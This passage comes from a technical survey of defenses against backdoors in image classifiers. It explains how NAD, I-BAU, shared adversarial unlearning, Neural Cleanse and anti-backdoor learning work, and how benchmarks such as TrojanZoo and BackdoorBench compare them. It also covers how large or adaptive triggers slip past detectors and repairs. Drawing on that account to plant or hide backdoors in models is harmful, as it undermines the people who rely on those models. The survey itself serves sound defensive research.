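With 5% of the clean training images, NAD lowered the average ASR of six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while plain fine-tuning lowered it only to 37.36%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.66 percentage points. However, Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. In practice, they advise defenders to raise $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level.

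A more basic weakness is that NAD's teacher comes from the backdoored model. Dunnett and colleagues point out that it is unclear what NAD can achieve if fine-tuning fails to clean the teacher. Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 offer some evidence on this. The table gives the ASR before and after each defense, ordered roughly by how well plain fine-tuning worked.

| Attack | Before | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
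|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 98.90% | 1.26% | 0.73% | 0.96% |
| BadNets | 93.79% | 1.70% | 1.96% | 1.63% |
| SIG | 97.87% | 5.74% | 6.60% | 0.80% |
| Label-consistent | 99.93% | 10.76% | 8.53% | 3.52% |
| Input-Aware | 98.35% | 65.85% | 10.43% | 1.07% |
| Blended | 97.71% | 82.22% | 55.04% | 4.91% |
| SSBA | 97.07% | 90.04% | 70.77% | 2.80% |
| LF | 99.06% | 93.89% | 75.47% | 3.81% |

NAD did worst on the three attacks that plain fine-tuning hardly affected. On Input-Aware, however, NAD did much better than fine-tuning alone, so a student can end up cleaner than its teacher. More training can also make the student worse. When Li and colleagues ran NAD for 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to the "partially purified" teacher, and they recommend stopping early.

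A teacher trained from scratch on the clean images has no backdoor to pass on, but it is a poor classifier. In Li and colleagues' BadNets experiment, such teachers reached only 61% to 65% clean accuracy. Their students had an ASR below 5%, but the students' clean accuracy fell from 85.65% to between 74% and 80%. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead attribute NAD's shortcomings to its use of attention maps. They argue that NAD compares only attention features of the same order. Their method also matches the relations between features of different orders.

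### I-BAU: finding a substitute trigger and training it away

None of these methods shows the network a deliberate substitute for the trigger. Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) constructs one and trains the network to ignore it. A trigger such as the BadNets patch works on almost any image, so Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, look for a single change $\delta$ that does the most damage when added to every clean image:

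$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le C_\delta} \; H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $n$ clean images and their labels, and $C_\delta$ limits the size of the change. The inner search maximizes the error on the correct labels, so the defender doesn't have to guess the target class. The outer minimization trains the network to classify the changed images correctly.

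The obvious procedure is to find $\delta$, hold it fixed, take a training step on the altered images, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times. ASR differed widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. One reason is that the standard method builds $\delta$ by adding up changes designed for individual images, which can cancel each other out.

The other reason concerns the training step. Danskin's theorem allows an algorithm to treat $\delta$ as fixed in the outer step if $\delta$ is the true maximum, and Zeng and colleagues note that it also requires conditions that neural networks violate. In practice the search stops early. A change in the weights then also changes the $\delta$ that the search would return, and the simple procedure ignores this. With $\delta(\theta)$ for the result of the search, the full gradient is

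$$\nabla \psi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta H + \big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top} \nabla_\delta H$$

The first term treats the perturbation as fixed. The second corrects for its response to the weights, which I-BAU estimates with the implicit function theorem:

$$\nabla\delta(\theta) = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta} H\big)^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\delta,\theta} H$$

A one-dimensional example shows what the correction does. Let $H = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ and $\theta = 2$. The true maximum is at $\delta = 2$, where the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$ and its slope in $\theta$ is 2. Suppose the search stops halfway, at $\delta = 1$. The first term alone then gives a slope of 1. The second term is the slope of $H$ in $\delta$, which is 1, times $\nabla\delta$, which the implicit formula also gives as 1. Adding it brings the total to the correct value of 2.

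The correction is exact here because $H$ is quadratic in $\delta$. In a real network it is an approximation, and the implicit formula behind it assumes that $\nabla_\delta H = 0$. But where that is true, the second term vanishes and no correction is necessary. Zeng and colleagues rely on the fact that second-order optimization methods are known to tolerate rough estimates. Dunnett and colleagues object that the literature on this tolerance assumes a large training set, so I-BAU may overfit when there are few clean images. But Zeng and colleagues report that it still worked with 100 clean images, when all the methods they compared it with failed.

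The complete algorithm starts each round from $\delta = 0$, takes a few steps of the inner search, estimates the correction with an iterative solver, and updates the weights. In the single-target setting, it ran more than 13 times as fast as the most efficient alternative in the paper.

I-BAU assumes that one bounded pattern, added to any image, can substitute for the trigger. This assumption suits Blended but not attacks whose trigger varies from image to image, such as Input-Aware. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an ASR of 63.36% for Input-Aware on CIFAR-10 after I-BAU. Zhu and colleagues measured 8.92% for the same attack, dataset and network design, so I-BAU can work despite the mismatch.

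### Shared adversarial unlearning

Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) searches for a separate perturbation for each image, a slight change that makes the network misclassify it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Networks without backdoors also have adversarial examples, so many have nothing to do with a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues describe a related defense, PBE, whose developers found that adversarial examples for a backdoored network tended to be classified as the target class, though the share never exceeded 61%. Wei and colleagues argue that training on all adversarial examples wastes effort and lowers accuracy.

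SAU therefore compares the network under repair with a frozen copy of the victim. Suppose the search alters a photograph of a stop sign:

| Victim's answer | Answer of the network under repair | Could the image contain a working trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| speed limit | speed limit | yes |
| stop | warning | no |
| speed limit | warning | no |

If a trigger works on both the backdoored network and the repaired one, both assign the triggered image to the target class. That image is a shared adversarial example, meaning one that leads both networks to the same wrong answer. Not every shared adversarial example comes from a trigger, since both networks can make the same ordinary mistake.

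For each image, SAU looks for a bounded perturbation $\epsilon$ that maximizes

$$\frac{\lambda_3}{2}\Big[\text{CE}\big(p(\tilde x;\theta),y\big) + \text{CE}\big(p(\tilde x;\theta_{bd}),y\big)\Big] - \lambda_4\, \text{JS}\big(p(\tilde x;\theta),\, p(\tilde x;\theta_{bd})\big)$$

where $\tilde x = x + \epsilon$, $\theta$ holds the weights under repair and $\theta_{bd}$ those of the victim. CE is the classification loss, and its two terms reward fooling each network. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are, so subtracting it rewards agreement. SAU then updates the weights with the ordinary loss on clean images plus

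$$-\,\mathbb{I}(\tilde y \ne y)\, \log\big(1 - p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x;\theta)\big)$$

where $\tilde y$ is the victim's answer and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. If the network under repair gives the victim's wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.30. At 0.1 it is 0.11.

This penalty decreases whenever the network moves away from the backdoored model's wrong prediction, even toward another wrong one. SAU can therefore stop the network from predicting the attacker's chosen class without making it predict the correct one. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, SAU lowered ASR to 6.14%, but the network classified only 64.89% of triggered images correctly. Against SIG, the figures were 1.67% and 57.96%.

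SAU also needs the trigger to fit within its search limit. Wei and colleagues set this limit so that no pixel value could change by more than 0.2. The largest pixel change from WaNet's warp averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU removed the backdoor, but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, where SAU failed.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger before it changes the network at all. Its class-by-class search for small patterns rests on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class. For class $y_t$, Wang and colleagues look for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that solve

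$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\, |m|$$

over the clean images $x$, where $\ell$ is the classification loss. The function $A$ replaces each pixel with $(1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$, so a mask value of 1 overwrites the pixel and 0 leaves it alone. $|m|$ adds up the mask values and thus measures the size of the pattern. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs, so that the pattern moves more than 99% of the images into class $y_t$ and is otherwise as small as possible.

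Neural Cleanse then tests for outliers, flagging a class if its pattern is unusually small and its anomaly index exceeds 2. Suppose the pattern sizes for ten classes are 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 74, 77 and 80. The median size is 69, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying that distance by the standard constant 1.4826 gives 8.9. The smallest pattern is 54 below the median, so its anomaly index is 54/8.9, or about 6.1, and its class is flagged.

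If the test flags a class, Wang and colleagues offer two repairs. One prunes the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. The other, unlearning, adds that trigger to some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the network on them. Dunnett and colleagues categorize Neural Cleanse as a pruning method, but unlearning worked better in the original experiments. In a face-recognition network with a more elaborate trigger, pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced the reconstructed trigger's ASR to 10.1%, but the real trigger's ASR was still 87.3%. Unlearning reduced the real trigger's ASR to 3.7%.

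If no class crosses the threshold, Neural Cleanse returns the network unchanged. If the smallest pattern in the example had been 55 instead of 15, its index would have been 1.6 and Neural Cleanse would not have repaired the network. Large triggers can escape detection because their reconstructed patterns are also large. On 32×32-pixel images of traffic signs, detection failed when the white square was larger than 14×14 pixels. Detection also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor, because infected classes were no longer rare.

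Two papers report results for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoning in the standard attacks, but the results differ on which backdoors it removes. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the defense.

| Attack | Wei and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% → 1.27% | 93.79% → 0.90% |
| Blended | 99.92% → 99.92% | 97.71% → 84.31% |
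| Input-Aware | 98.26% → 0.76% | 98.35% → 98.98% |
| LF | 99.28% → 1.41% | 99.06% → 99.06% |
| SIG | 98.27% → 98.27% | 97.87% → 97.87% |
| SSBA | 97.86% → 0.58% | 97.07% → 97.07% |
| WaNet | 89.73% → 7.53% | 98.90% → 98.90% |

Where the two numbers in a cell are identical, the test most likely never flagged a backdoor. Against LF, SSBA and WaNet, the method succeeded almost completely in one paper and had no effect in the other, as expected of a repair that depends on a threshold. Averages hide these extremes. Wei and colleagues report a mean ASR of 29.96% after Neural Cleanse, but none of their seven models had an ASR near that value.

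The search also slows as the number of classes grows. A full scan of a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, although stopping unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours. For this reason, Dunnett and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10.

### Anti-backdoor learning

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) often appears in the same results tables, but it trains a new model on the poisoned dataset instead of repairing a trained one. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) is based on the observation that networks learn triggers faster than objects. In six of the nine attacks they examined on CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean images was still falling steadily.

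ABL widens this gap and then exploits it. In the first stage it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image and $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 0.5. An image with a loss of 0.9 gets ordinary training. If its loss falls to 0.2, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images should hover around the threshold, while poisoned ones drop so quickly that they end up below it. ABL then isolates the images with the lowest losses, typically 1% of the dataset.

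With 50,000 images and a poisoning ratio of 10%, this step can isolate at most 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. If those were deleted, the network could still learn the backdoor from the remaining 4,500 or more. In the second stage, ABL therefore trains normally on the remaining images while increasing the loss on the isolated ones, which breaks the link between the trigger and its class. Li and colleagues found that isolating 1% was enough even when half the dataset was poisoned. However, the method depends on most of the isolated images being poisoned, and with some attacks they are not.

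Wu and colleagues list ABL as an in-training defense, which takes a poisoned dataset as input. They list plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, NAD, I-BAU, SAU and Neural Cleanse as post-training defenses, which take a backdoored model and some clean images. ABL doesn't require images known to be clean, but the defender must have the poisoned dataset and control the whole training run.

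## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested plain fine-tuning against BadNets on two sets of victim models. Both sets used CIFAR-10, closely related 18-layer networks and the same 3×3 patch. Fine-tuning ran both times for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, using 5% of the clean training images. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 1.5% on average in the first set but was still 36.9% in the second. Neural attention distillation (NAD) left an ASR of 1.4% in the first set and 48% in the second.

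The difference came from how the victims had learned the backdoor. The first set was trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, with 10% of the images poisoned. The second was trained for 40 epochs at 0.1, with 5% poisoned. When Xu and colleagues trained three new victims with 5% of the images poisoned but the first set's epochs and learning rate, fine-tuning reduced ASR to 2.0%. When they changed the learning rate but kept the 40 epochs, ASR after fine-tuning was 13.2%.

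Most defense papers test on backdoored models trained by their own authors, so two papers can report opposite results for the same defense without either containing an error. The attacks also vary. Pang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *TROJANZOO* that the papers introducing two well-known attacks used triggers of different shape, size and transparency, on different datasets and networks.

### TrojanZoo

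Pang and colleagues released TrojanZoo in 2020 and describe it as the first open-source platform for evaluating backdoor attacks and defenses under shared conditions. It includes 12 attacks and 15 defenses, and their experiments use 8 of the attacks and 12 of the defenses. Each result is an average over ten backdoored models, with 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per model.

TrojanZoo has ten measures for defenses, and which ones apply depends on the type of defense. For repairs, they include the fall in attack success rate (ASR), the fall in clean accuracy and the network's average confidence in its answers. For input filters, TrojanZoo reports true and false positive rates. For detectors, it records how abnormal the suspected class looks, how large the reconstructed trigger is and how much that trigger overlaps with the real one. It also measures how long every defense takes to run.

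Most of the 15 defenses are filters or detectors. Only fine-pruning and adversarial retraining, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, are purely repair methods. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), NAD and most other current repair methods came later. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 before and after each repair.

| Attack | Distinguishing feature | No defense | Fine-pruning | Adversarial retraining |
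|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 93.3% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| TrojanNN | patch designed to activate rarely used neurons | 99.9% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Reflection | trigger looks like a reflection | 99.8% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Targeted Backdoor | patch at a random position | 96.7% | 58.7% | 10.5% |
| Latent Backdoor | backdoor sits in the internal features | 100.0% | 72.4% | 9.9% |
| ESB | extra module that recognizes the trigger | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
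| ABE | clean and triggered features look alike | 95.3% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| IMC | trigger and model optimized together | 100.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |

Adversarial retraining removed more backdoors but lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 11 points, while fine-pruning changed it by less than half a point. Pang and colleagues conclude that repairs trade accuracy against robustness. They think fine-pruning fails on Latent Backdoor and IMC because these attacks optimize over all the neurons, so pruning dormant ones has little effect. That explanation doesn't cover Targeted Backdoor, where fine-pruning also left more than half of the ASR.

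Comparisons need a common definition of ASR before they can share a threshold. In seven of the eight rows, adversarial retraining left an ASR of about 10%. TrojanZoo's formula for ASR includes images of the target class, so a model without a backdoor would score about the same, and the backdoors were probably gone. But all seven repairs would have failed the test used by Xu and colleagues, who count a backdoor as removed only if ASR is at most 5%.

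Two further experiments cast doubt on repairs that seemed successful. Pang and colleagues repaired a model by unlearning, once with the real trigger and once with the one that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed. Neural Cleanse then found no backdoor. But ABS, a detector that looks for neurons that raise one class's score abnormally, found a small pattern for each of the ten classes that made the model assign about 94% of images to that class. Before the repair, it had found such a pattern only for the attacker's target class. Nobody had planted the new patterns, so they are weaker evidence that the original backdoor survived than that unlearning made the network easier to fool.

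In the other experiment, the attacker knew the defense. Pang and colleagues adapted IMC to each of four defenses, including adversarial retraining, and the adapted attack did much better against each. With a 6×6 trigger, it lowered the detection rate of the input filter STRIP by more than 0.85. A platform that runs only standard attacks therefore measures how defenses do against attackers who haven't prepared for them.

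### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench, which Wu and colleagues first published in 2022, covers more repair methods. Its code has four main parts:

1. An input module supplies clean data and network designs.
2. An attack module produces either a poisoned dataset or, if the attacker controls training, a finished model and its trigger.
3. A defense module takes a poisoned dataset, or a backdoored model and a small set of clean images.
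4. An evaluation and analysis module measures clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy, and provides tools for inspecting the network.

Every experiment follows a shared protocol, with the same stages from preparing the data to scoring the result. The project's website has a public leaderboard and a "model zoo", from which anyone can download the poisoned data and the models before and after each defense. Researchers can therefore test a new defense on the same backdoored models used to test earlier ones, which avoids the mismatch between Xu and colleagues' two sets of models.

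The extended version appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025. Its reported total of experiments is not directly comparable with the 2022 total.

| | 2022 paper | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the code | 8 | 20 |
| Defenses in the code | 9 | 32 |
| Attacks × defenses evaluated | 8 × 9 | 12 × 16 |
| Datasets | 4 | 4 |
| Network designs | 5 | 4 |
| Poisoning ratios | 5 | 5 |
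| Full grid of attack–defense pairs | 7,200 | 15,360 |
| Number of pairs reported | 8,000 | 11,492 |

The 8,000 "pairs" of 2022 include 800 runs with no defense. The journal version's 11,492 pairs cover about three quarters of its full grid. Some of the missing combinations are probably impossible. For instance, attacks that keep labels correct cannot reach a poisoning ratio of 10% on CIFAR-100. ANP relies on batch normalization, but two of the four networks, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, use a different kind.

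Wu and colleagues also replaced most of the networks in the journal version, dropping EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large and DenseNet-161 and adding ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16. In 2022 they had trained every network with a basic recipe, and EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18.

The choice of defenses also affects the comparison. Wu and colleagues include classic methods and ones recently published at leading venues, but leave out those that are hard to reproduce because they have many settings or give variable results. This selection makes the benchmark more reliable but biases it toward simpler methods. Testing defenses on the same victims also exposes them all to those victims' flaws.

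### The amount of clean data

Developers have tested their defenses with clean data budgets ranging from 1% of the training set for ANP to 10% for Neural Cleanse.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the budget by running fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning on ten models backdoored with BadNets and ten trained the same way without poisoned images. The unpoisoned models show how much a defense harms a model that has no backdoor to remove. In this table, a backdoor counts as removed if ASR is at most 5%. At each of three budgets, one fine-pruning run failed to finish.

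| Clean data | Fine-pruning: accuracy loss on twins | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: accuracy loss on twins | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 3.19 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
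| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning is clearly the better defense with 5% of the data, because fine-tuning hardly ever works with so little, but both remove every backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy when they use all of it. The papers that introduced fine-pruning, NAD, ANP and Neural Cleanse report accuracy losses between 0.2 and 3.6 points for their own methods. Changing the amount of data can shift fine-pruning's accuracy loss across nearly that whole range, even on models without a backdoor.

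Changing the amount of clean data can also change the amount of training. Xu and colleagues always fine-tuned for ten epochs, so a defender with 100% of the data took 20 times as many training steps as one with 5%. As the amount of data grows, fine-tuning's accuracy loss first rises and then falls, probably because the extra steps move the weights further before the clean set is large enough to preserve accuracy. A comparison that varies the data budget should therefore also report the number of steps.

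### Hyperparameters

A defense's hyperparameters are the settings its user chooses before running it, such as a learning rate or a pruning threshold. In Xu and colleagues' models, plain fine-tuning for ten epochs removed 0 of 14 backdoors at a learning rate of 0.01 (average remaining ASR 85.6%), 1 of 14 at 0.02 (61.3%) and 14 of 14 at 0.05 (1.8%). A table with a single row for "fine-tuning" could therefore show it removing none of the backdoors or all of them, depending on the learning rate used.

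Wu and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity on CIFAR-10 by varying one important hyperparameter of each defense. They ran each defense against the BadNets and Blended attacks at a poisoning ratio of 5%.

- **NAD** depends on the weight it gives to matching the teacher's attention maps. A large weight severely reduced clean accuracy, while a small one failed to lower the ASR of Blended.
- **ANP** and channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) depend on where they cut. In both, the pruning setting had a very strong effect on ASR and on clean accuracy.
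- **I-BAU** and anti-backdoor learning (ABL) changed little.

A poor choice of settings therefore hurts NAD, ANP and CLP much more than I-BAU. The tests cover only two attacks and one hyperparameter per method, so they cannot show that I-BAU's settings are safe in general.

Researchers sometimes depart from the defaults in published comparisons. They have set ANP's threshold to 0.4 instead of 0.2, which is still within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 that Wu and Wang found workable on their own networks. They have also shortened FT-SAM's training schedule on ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. This gives FT-SAM fewer steps to change the weights, so a poor result could reflect the schedule instead of the method.

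### Information that a defender would not have

BackdoorBench's version of ANP chooses its threshold with help from the attacker's trigger. Xu and colleagues found the rule in the code:

1. Prune the network at a series of thresholds.
2. Discard every threshold at which clean accuracy falls by more than 10% of its original value.
3. Among the rest, choose the threshold with the lowest ASR on the triggered test images.

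A real defender could not carry out the third step. The rule also uses the test set both to choose the threshold and to report the result. On BackdoorBench's models backdoored with BadNets, ANP removed the backdoor in all 11 runs and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 6.50 points.

The twins show how the rule distorts the measured accuracy loss. In this experiment, the twins are models trained with 10 poisoned images out of 50,000, too few to plant a working BadNets backdoor. Their ASR is below 1% before any pruning, so the third step sets a threshold based on random variation. One run pruned nothing, while another lost 8.84 points of accuracy. The average loss was 2.49 points. When Xu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that doesn't use ASR, the average loss rose to 6.44 points. On the twins for WaNet, it rose from 1.78 to 6.79 points. Xu and colleagues had predicted that the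 two rules would agree to within a point.

These figures are for models without backdoors, so they do not show that ANP does more harm to a backdoored model. They matter to a defender who has downloaded a model and doesn't know whether it is backdoored. ANP would do moderate harm to a clean model under the benchmark's rule, and more than twice as much under a rule the defender could actually follow.

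The choice of rule also affects whether ANP works. In their own code, Xu and colleagues let ANP prune as far as possible without losing more than two points of accuracy on the defender's clean images. It removed only 3 of 14 backdoors and left an average ASR of 51%. It pruned nothing from three victim models trained with BackdoorBench's number of epochs and learning rate. When ANP instead pruned a fixed 20% of the neurons, it removed 5 of 8 backdoors but destroyed 2 of the 8 models.

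### Defenses with different access

Results tables often combine defenses that need different inputs. CLP needs only the model, most other repair methods also need clean images, and ABL needs the whole poisoned training set. Even two methods from the same paper differ in Wu and colleagues' classification, where batch-norm-statistics pruning uses clean images and EP uses the poisoned dataset.

In Xu and colleagues' results for Blended, ABL brought ASR to 5% or less in all eight BackdoorBench runs, while fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning never did. Comparing these methods on ASR alone can mislead, because ABL also lowered clean accuracy by 20.3 points on average. It also needs the training data, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use it. For someone who has the dataset, the relevant alternatives to ABL are other methods that filter the data or train safely on it.

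The reverse comparison is also unfair. A defense with 2,500 clean images should beat CLP, and if it only matches CLP, then CLP has achieved the same result with less data. Grouping a table's rows by what each defense receives would show both cases.

### One run or several

The random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, determines the starting weights, the order of the training images and which images are poisoned. Wu and colleagues note that attack performance often varies widely when they repeat an experiment, and that the choice of poisoned images matters most at low poisoning ratios. Even so, each entry on their public leaderboard comes from a single seed.

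In three of Xu and colleagues' 11 runs of WaNet, the backdoor was weak. Before any defense, those three models had ASRs of 36.9%, 64.1% and 75.1%, while the other eight were between 93.8% and 98.8%. The three weak models had normal clean accuracy. A study with one seed would have had a better than one in four chance of testing its defenses on a weak backdoor. A simple precaution is to require a minimum ASR before the defense starts, which Xu and colleagues set at 90%.

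Chance also affects the defenses, some far more than others. On the BadNets twins, fine-tuning reduced accuracy by an average of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21), while ANP reduced it by 2.49 points (0.39 to 4.60). A single seed would therefore give a fair estimate of fine-tuning's accuracy loss but a very unreliable one of ANP's.

Neural Cleanse removed the BadNets backdoor in 8 of 11 runs, and in the other three its detector missed the backdoor. This variation between runs may partly explain why Wei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues reported opposite results for Neural Cleanse on three attacks. Repeated runs would show how often the defense works, which is more informative here than an average attack success rate.

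### Default or tuned settings

Researchers disagree about whether to run every defense at its default settings or to tune each one. The main argument for defaults is that a defender cannot measure ASR, and so could have used a setting fixed in advance but not one tuned on triggered images. Defaults also prevent researchers from tuning their own method carefully while leaving its rivals untuned. Xu and colleagues cite audits in other areas of machine learning where such an advantage shrank once researchers tuned every method with the same care.

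The argument against using default settings is that they suit the networks, datasets and attacks on which someone chose them. At BackdoorBench's settings, for example, NAD removed none of the backdoors in Xu and colleagues' own models. They traced the failure to the teacher, which had kept the backdoor after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. With a teacher fine-tuned at 0.05, NAD removed 13 of 14. Anyone comparing defenses only at their defaults would have blamed NAD for a badly chosen learning rate. But Xu and colleagues could tell that the teacher was still backdoored only because they had the trigger.

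A defender can measure clean accuracy and tune on it, but simply picking the setting with the highest accuracy fails, because the settings that barely change the network usually score highest. In Xu and colleagues' models, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 lowered clean accuracy by about 1.2 points and almost never removed the backdoor, while a rate of 0.05 lowered accuracy by about 4.3 points and always removed it.

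A better rule is to make the defense as strong as possible without losing more than a set amount of accuracy. Fine-pruning works this way, and Li and colleagues recommend much the same for NAD. ANP's poor results with a limit of two points suggest that the size of the limit strongly affects the outcome, so a fair comparison would set the same limit for every defense.

Defenders could also plant backdoors in their own models, tune the defense on those, and use the same settings on the suspect model. This requires no knowledge of the real trigger, but it assumes that good settings carry over from one backdoored model to another. The gap between 1.5% and 36.9% for identical fine-tuning shows that they may not.

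Results at default settings estimate what a user would get, while tuned results show the best a method can achieve. BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 results mix the two, since its code uses the real trigger to tune ANP's threshold on each backdoored model but runs fine-tuning in the same table at a fixed learning rate.

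## Scores that combine backdoor removal with accuracy loss

Zhu and colleagues tested nine defenses against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Each test produced a clean accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR), for a total of 180 numbers on a single dataset and network. The two measures often rank defenses differently. Against the LF attack, fine-pruning left an ASR of 21.32% and a clean accuracy of 92.05%, while anti-backdoor learning (ABL) left 0.86% and 71.68%. To say which did better, a reader has to decide how many points of accuracy a point of ASR is worth, and a combined score applies one such weighting to the whole table.

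To compute a combined score, researchers have to measure both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, but many papers leave one out. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defense papers at AI conferences report ASR, but only about 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares are about 80% and 39%. ASR alone can be very misleading. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poisoning, the defense AIBD reduced average ASR to 0.0% but left average clean accuracy at 3.5%.

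### The defense effectiveness rating

Zhu and colleagues introduced the most common combined score, the defense effectiveness rating (DER), in their 2023 paper on FT-SAM:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{pre}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{post}}) - \max(0,\ \text{ACC}_{\text{pre}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{post}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here ACC is clean accuracy, and "pre" and "post" mean before and after the defense. The score runs from 0 to 1, though papers often print it as a percentage. A score of 1 means ASR fell from 100% to 0% with no loss of accuracy. A score of 0 means accuracy fell from 100% to 0% and ASR did not fall. The two max functions, known as the clip, count any rise in ASR or accuracy as zero change.

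Wu and colleagues adopted DER in the extended BackdoorBench and call it the defense effectiveness rate. *PBP* (2024) uses it for programs that detect malware rather than image classifiers, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses it to compare detectors of triggered inputs with repair methods.

Some constructed cases show how DER behaves:

| Case | ASR | Clean accuracy | Calculation | DER |
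|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defense does nothing | 100% → 100% | 93% → 93% | (0 − 0 + 1) / 2 | 0.5 |
| The model is reduced to guessing | 100% → 10% | 93% → 10% | (0.90 − 0.83 + 1) / 2 | 0.535 |
| ASR halves at no cost | 100% → 50% | 93% → 93% | (0.50 − 0 + 1) / 2 | 0.75 |
| The backdoor is gone, at a cost of 50 points | 100% → 0% | 93% → 43% | (1 − 0.50 + 1) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Perfect repair of a weaker attack | 60% → 0% | 93% → 93% | (0.60 − 0 + 1) / 2 | 0.8 |

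A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, so most of the scores that matter are above 0.5 and can make a defense seem more effective than it is. If an attack starts at 100% ASR and the repair doesn't reduce accuracy, DER equals 1 minus half the remaining ASR. A DER of 0.90 then means that the trigger still works on 20% of images. Under the same conditions, an ASR of 5% corresponds to a DER of 0.975.

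The second row describes a wrecked model, since guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes gives 10% accuracy, yet the model still scores higher than an untouched one. A wrecked model's score depends largely on which class it favors. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) applied channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) to a network with a WaNet backdoor. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 10.23% and an ASR of 100%, so it was probably assigning almost every image to the target class, and its DER was 0.084. If it had assigned every image to another class, its accuracy would have been about the same, but its ASR would have been zero and its DER about 0.58.

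### Equal weights and unequal starting points

The tie at 0.75 occurs because the score gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' LF tests produced a near tie. ABL removed 20.46 more points of ASR than fine-pruning but lost 20.37 more points of accuracy, so ABL scored 0.8844 and fine-pruning scored 0.8839. Fine-pruning would have scored higher if accuracy had slightly more weight.

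Weighting backdoor removal and accuracy loss equally is arbitrary, because the right weights depend on what the classifier is for, and a benchmark's designers can't know that. Suppose that one image in 1,000 carries the trigger. Based on clean accuracy, the fine-pruned model would misclassify about 80 of the 1,000 and the ABL model about 283, so fine-pruning is clearly better if all errors matter equally. But an attacker chooses when to use the trigger, and misreading one stop sign at a busy junction could do more harm than 200 ordinary mistakes.

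DER also depends on how strong the attack was before the defense. Zhu and colleagues' study includes a version of BadNets that moves each image to the next class in the list rather than to a single target class. On Tiny ImageNet, its ASR was only 27.81% before any defense, so DER could not exceed 0.639. The best defense, FT-SAM, scored 0.610.

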